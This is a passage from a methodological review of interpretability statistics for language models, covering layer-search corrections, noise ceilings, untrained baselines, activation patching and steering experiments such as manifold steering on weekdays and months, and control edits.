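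An RSA study has the same problem if it puts every item into one instruction, such as "Is the writer an expert?" Repeating the analysis with about ten wordings of the instruction would show how much the score depends on the wording.

### Correcting for a search over layers

Researchers often compute a score at every layer and report the highest. If the scores from a 32-layer model were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test by chance 81% of the time. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower but hard to calculate directly.

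A permutation test can repeat the search for the highest score on shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares representations across models, applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes all the scores and keeps the highest. Repeating this shows how high the best score tends to be by chance. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between layers.

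The correction can be large. Noël estimated the chance level for published test-recognition scores by randomly swapping the labels "evaluation" and "deployment" before computing each direction. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the best layer's score with swapped labels averaged between 70% and 116% of the published value. Resampling the items also typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth, so a claim about where a model represents something needs an error margin too.

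To compare corrected scores across models, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) rescales each score so that a threshold, set at a high percentile of the shuffled scores, becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this can change the order of the models. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.42 with a threshold of 0.16. Their rescaled scores are 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and 0.26/0.84 = 0.31, so the small model now ranks higher. Reporting the raw scores and thresholds as well lets readers see why the order changed.

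### The highest score that noise allows

A low score may mean that the geometry predicts behavior poorly or that the behavioral measurements are noisy. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect predictor would get despite that noise. In brain research, Schütt and colleagues estimate its upper limit with the distance matrix that best fits all subjects, and its lower limit by fitting a matrix to all but one subject and testing it on the subject left out.

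For a single language model, the noise comes mainly from sampling its answers. A researcher can split repeated answers into two halves and build a behavior matrix from each. If the two matrices correlate at 0.60, the matrix from all the answers has a reliability of about 2 × 0.60/1.60, or 0.75. A perfect predictor would then correlate with that matrix at about √0.75, or 0.87. A behavioral score based on exact next-token probabilities has no sampling noise, so its ceiling is 1.

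Holding length constant lowers the ceiling on the correlation. If length explains 25% of the variance in this behavior matrix and noise accounts for another 25%, activations can explain at most the remaining 50%, so the ceiling for the partial correlation is √(0.50/0.75), or 0.82. A score close to the ceiling is not evidence against a confound, because the effect of length on behavior is as repeatable as any other effect.

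### Untrained models as a baseline

A score can be well above chance even when the model has learned nothing, as it was for the untrained GPT2-XL on brain data. He and colleagues found another example using prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". They trained probes on the final activations of an untrained Pythia-6.9B to predict whether the answer was the first or second name, and the probes were 92.8% accurate. Every prompt had a counterpart with the same words but the names' roles reversed, so the probes could not get the answer from the words alone. However, even random weights preserve information about word order.

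For RSA, a researcher can compute the same score for several copies of the model with random weights, then test whether the trained model scores higher. The bootstrap should use the same drawn items for the trained and untrained models. Suppose a trained model scores 0.40 and an untrained one 0.33, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.07 would have a standard error of 0.071, too large to distinguish the difference from zero. But a set of items that raises one score usually raises the other. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.022, about a third of the difference itself.

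## Testing the link by changing the activations

Statistical adjustment works only for surface features that the researcher has thought of and measured. In an intervention, the researcher keeps the prompt fixed, changes an activation while the model processes the prompt, and checks whether the behavior changes. The prompt's length, words and layout are the same in the edited and unedited runs, so they cannot explain a difference between the runs, even if nobody measured them.

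The near-perfect RSA score for the four messages about cooking and tax doesn't show whether the model uses the activations to produce its answers. To test this, a researcher could run the 10-token message A and replace its activation, (3, 4), with that of the 80-token message D, (24, 32). If the probability of "yes" stays at 0.12, the model gets its answer from somewhere else. If it rises to 0.70, the model uses this activation. But the result wouldn't show whether expertise or length matters, because the new activation comes from a longer message. An intervention holds the features of the text constant, but not those encoded in the new activation.

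### Patching and steering

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a technique with three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save an activation, such as the last token's at layer 20.
2. Run the model on a second prompt and overwrite the activation at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

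The copied states in Velmurugan's study of animals and numbers were patches of this kind.

Steering adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing it. In contrastive activation addition, a common version, the researcher writes *N* pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and averages the differences between their activations:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

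The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

One successful edit is not enough to test a claim about distances, because the claim predicts *how much* the behavior should change. If prompt A's activation is closer to prompt B's than to prompt C's, patching in B's activation should change the model's answer to A less than patching in C's. A researcher can repeat this for many pairs of prompts and correlate the distance between the two activations with the change in behavior. All the prompts should have the same length, or the patches will also transfer information about length.

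The choice of layer also matters because the last token's activation after the final layer completely determines the next-token prediction. Patching that activation always reproduces the source prompt's answer, so the test would return the ordinary RSA score. A patch in an earlier layer can fail to reproduce the answer, so it is informative when it succeeds.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

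The most direct test of a geometric claim so far is *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 49 questions about weekdays (such as "What day is four days after Monday?"), 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages.

For each question, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and the probabilities of the possible answers. They reduced the activations to their 64 strongest directions, then averaged activations and probabilities over all questions with the same correct answer. The weekdays, for example, gave seven average activations and seven average output distributions. They drew one smooth curve through the average activations and another through the average outputs. The curves were closed loops for weekdays and months and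 open lines for letters and ages.

They then measured distances along each curve. For outputs, they added up the Hellinger distances over many small steps. The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows how strongly distances along the output curve correlate with two kinds of distance between activations.

| Questions | Along the activation curve | Straight line between activations |
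|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

#### Why the correlations are so high

Two curves that visit the same concepts in the same order will have correlated distances almost regardless of their other differences. Suppose five concepts lie at positions 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 along one curve and at 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6 along the other. The steps are 1, 2, 1, 2 on the first curve and 2, 1, 2, 1 on the second, so each long step on one matches a short step on the other. The ten pairwise distances still correlate at 0.875. With 91 concepts, the number of ages in the study, the same pattern of steps gives a correlation above 0.999.

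For letters and ages, the researchers also supplied the order themselves. If the 91 average activations for ages were all equally far apart, they would contain no information about which ages are close. A curve drawn through them in order of age would have nearly equal steps, so distances along it would still correlate almost perfectly with distances along the output curve, even though the straight-line distances between the activations would have no correlation with them at all.

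The straight-line scores of 0.71 and 0.36 are therefore better evidence of real order in the activations than the two scores of 0.999. The loops are also more informative, because Wurgaft and colleagues took the order of the weekdays and months from the activations. The score of 0.89 for months also shows that near-perfect agreement is not automatic.

#### Steering along the curve

The steering experiments are stronger evidence because they test activations between the averages. For each pair of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues marked 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the two average activations. On 16 prompts, they set the last token's activation to each point in turn and averaged the resulting output probabilities.

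Along the curve, the probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers computed the distance from each output distribution *p* to the nearest distribution *q* on the output curve, and added up the results over the path:

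$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The sum inside the logarithm measures overlap and equals 1 when the distributions are identical.

They also ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the output curve, used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce those outputs, and measured how closely the activations it found followed the activation curve (*R*²). The last column gives the same measure for a straight line.

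| Questions | Total distance from natural outputs, curve | Total distance, straight line | *R*², reverse search | *R*², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along a straight line produced outputs about 2.8 times as far from natural ones as steering along the activation curve. Spread over 50 points, the weekday totals correspond to typical overlaps of 0.993 for the curve and 0.982 for the line, a small difference. For ages, the overlaps are 0.90 and 0.76. The reverse search is good evidence because the optimizer started from a straight line and was given no information about the activation curve.

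However, the two kinds of steering also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Curve steering changed only the 64 strongest directions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average. Losing the rest of the prompt's activation might itself make outputs less natural. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 directions would be a fairer comparison. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that straight-line steering produced outputs farther from the intended distributions than steering along a curve did.

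Length is unlikely to explain these results, because the questions in each set share a template and barely differ in length. The narrow scope of the results is a bigger limitation. The model has only four layers left to run, so it is not surprising that an average "Thursday" activation leads to the answer "Thursday". The answers are also the concepts themselves, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for something like refusal, where the geometry would affect behavior less directly.

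### An edit that follows the answer's letter

An edit built from prompts can carry any feature that differed between those prompts. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built steering vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. An edit toward "expected" made the models favor C, which could be an effect of either the meaning or the letter.

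To find out, they kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. The table shows how much the edits shifted the models' log probabilities toward the original letter and toward the intended meaning, after subtracting the effect of random edits.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Toward the original letter | Toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
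| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so only the other rows can distinguish them. In all five reassignments that Gao and colleagues tested, the edit followed the letter more than the meaning. When they built the vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

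The result did not hold on another dataset, about whether everyday actions are good or bad, where the edits mainly followed the meaning. But a successful edit alone doesn't show whether it followed the meaning. Length can confound an edit in the same way. If the prompts with the concept are longer than those without it, the average difference between their activations includes whatever the model encodes about length.

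### Activations that no prompt produces

Edits can also push activations outside their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1). This point is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disk, even though both coordinates came from natural activations.

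An edit that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, the output can change as predicted for the wrong reason. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could.

The size of the edit can be extreme. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) scrambled the example pairs in prompts that demonstrated a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They then tried to restore the correct answers by editing the last token's activation. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the effect of patching in activations from the unscrambled prompt at that layer and every later one.

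| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the unscrambled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for scrambled and unscrambled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. An edit that works only at 26 times the natural distance is weak evidence that natural distances predict behavior.

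A small edit that doesn't change the model's behavior is also hard to interpret. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull slightly altered activations back toward natural ones. The model may also store the information at other tokens or layers, or the edit may be too small to matter, as it probably was when Gjølbye and colleagues removed a few difficulty directions.

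Researchers can check how unusual an edited activation *a* is with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much natural activations vary in each direction:

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags edits with a distance above 2 by default. But normally distributed activations with *d* dimensions typically have a distance of √*d*, or 64 for 4,096 dimensions, so setting the threshold from held-out natural activations is safer.

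#### Checking what the model does next

A more demanding test is whether the model then uses the edited value. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each new state. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation, left the written text unchanged, and let the model predict the next state.

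In two versions of the task, 80% and 91% of predictions after the edit matched the next move applied to the flipped bit, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the predictions changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model toward a particular answer. This is strong evidence that the model computes from the edited value, though the test requires a task whose rules the researcher knows exactly.

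### Effective directions without predictive distances

Steering can work well even when geometry predicts little about its effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors for seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal, in four models. Raj then steered each behavior while measuring the other six, and set the size of every edit to 20% of the typical activation's norm.

If geometry predicted behavior, steering toward one behavior would most affect the behaviors with similar vectors. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two vectors correlated at 0.29 with the change in one behavior when the model was steered toward the other. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.042. The angle between two vectors therefore gave some indication of whether a behavior would increase or decrease, but almost none of how much it would change.

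*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found that, across 50 behaviors, the distance between the activations for positive and negative examples of a behavior had no meaningful relationship with how well steering worked. Neither study tested distances between individual prompts, so neither refutes an RSA result, but they show that successful steering doesn't confirm one.

### Controls for an edit

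Four controls address most of these problems.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random edits of equal size | Any disturbance this large would change the behavior |
| An edit built from a length contrast | The edit works because it carries length |
| Edits toward an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction would have the same effect |
| A comparison of output lengths | The edit changed the length of the answer, and the score followed |

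#### Random edits

Random edits can themselves change a model's behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the type of event in a model's output, and a single random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 percentage points. At the same strength, the real edit raised the rate by 17.1 points compared with no edit, but by 23.7 compared with the random edit. One random direction may be unusual, so researchers should use many. Raj used 20 for each of 109 edits. On average, the real edits changed the target behavior by 0.124 and the random ones by almost nothing.

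Matching a random edit to the size of the real edit is still a weak control. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the real edit is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B, so random edits almost never point in a similar direction to the real one. Edits of equal size can also disrupt the model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matched edits on how much they changed the model's predictions for unrelated prompts.

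Luo and colleagues also built edits from the real pairs of prompts but flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random. None of 320 random edits matched the effect of the real edit, which was meant to reduce flattery, but 4 of 320 sign-flipped edits exceeded it. Those four were close to copies of the real edit, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 to it. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how closely such control edits align with the real one.

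#### A length edit

A researcher can build a length edit by writing short and long versions of the same prompts and averaging the differences between their activations. If this edit changes the behavior as much as the concept edit does, length could explain the result. Prompt length and answer length may need separate edits. The direction that Merzouk and colleagues used to lengthen and shorten answers would work for answer length.

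A concept edit that has a low cosine with the length edit could still affect behavior through length. Gao and colleagues split their steering vector into a part that affects the choice of letter and a remainder. The letter part had only 15.4% of the squared norm, or a cosine of 0.39 with the whole vector, but it retained 96.3% of the effect on letter choice, while the remainder retained 1.0%. A researcher can split a concept edit into a length part and a remainder in the same way and test each separately, much as Haim and McNamee did with direction and norm.

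#### Unrelated concepts

Shih and colleagues' results show why random edits cannot replace edits toward other concepts as a control. In Qwen, the steering vector had an effect of 0.544, but a vector for a different task, scaled to the same size, had an effect of at least 0.612, so the effect was not specific to the task. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175, so that comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific. In Llama, the effect was specific, since the right vector had an effect of 0.824 and the other task's vector had an effect of at most 0.085.

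#### Output length

Steering often changes how much a model writes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), unsteered answers in one condition averaged several hundred tokens and steered ones were far shorter, so the researchers compared only the first 50 tokens of each. Some of Raj's edits made Llama 3.1 write until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded those cases, which is reasonable for scoring the text but hides an effect of the edits.

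Researchers should report answer lengths for every condition, including the random edits. If the lengths differ, researchers can score a fixed number of opening tokens or, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, only the next-token probabilities. Adjusting statistically for answer length is riskier, because the edit may affect the measured behavior partly by changing length.
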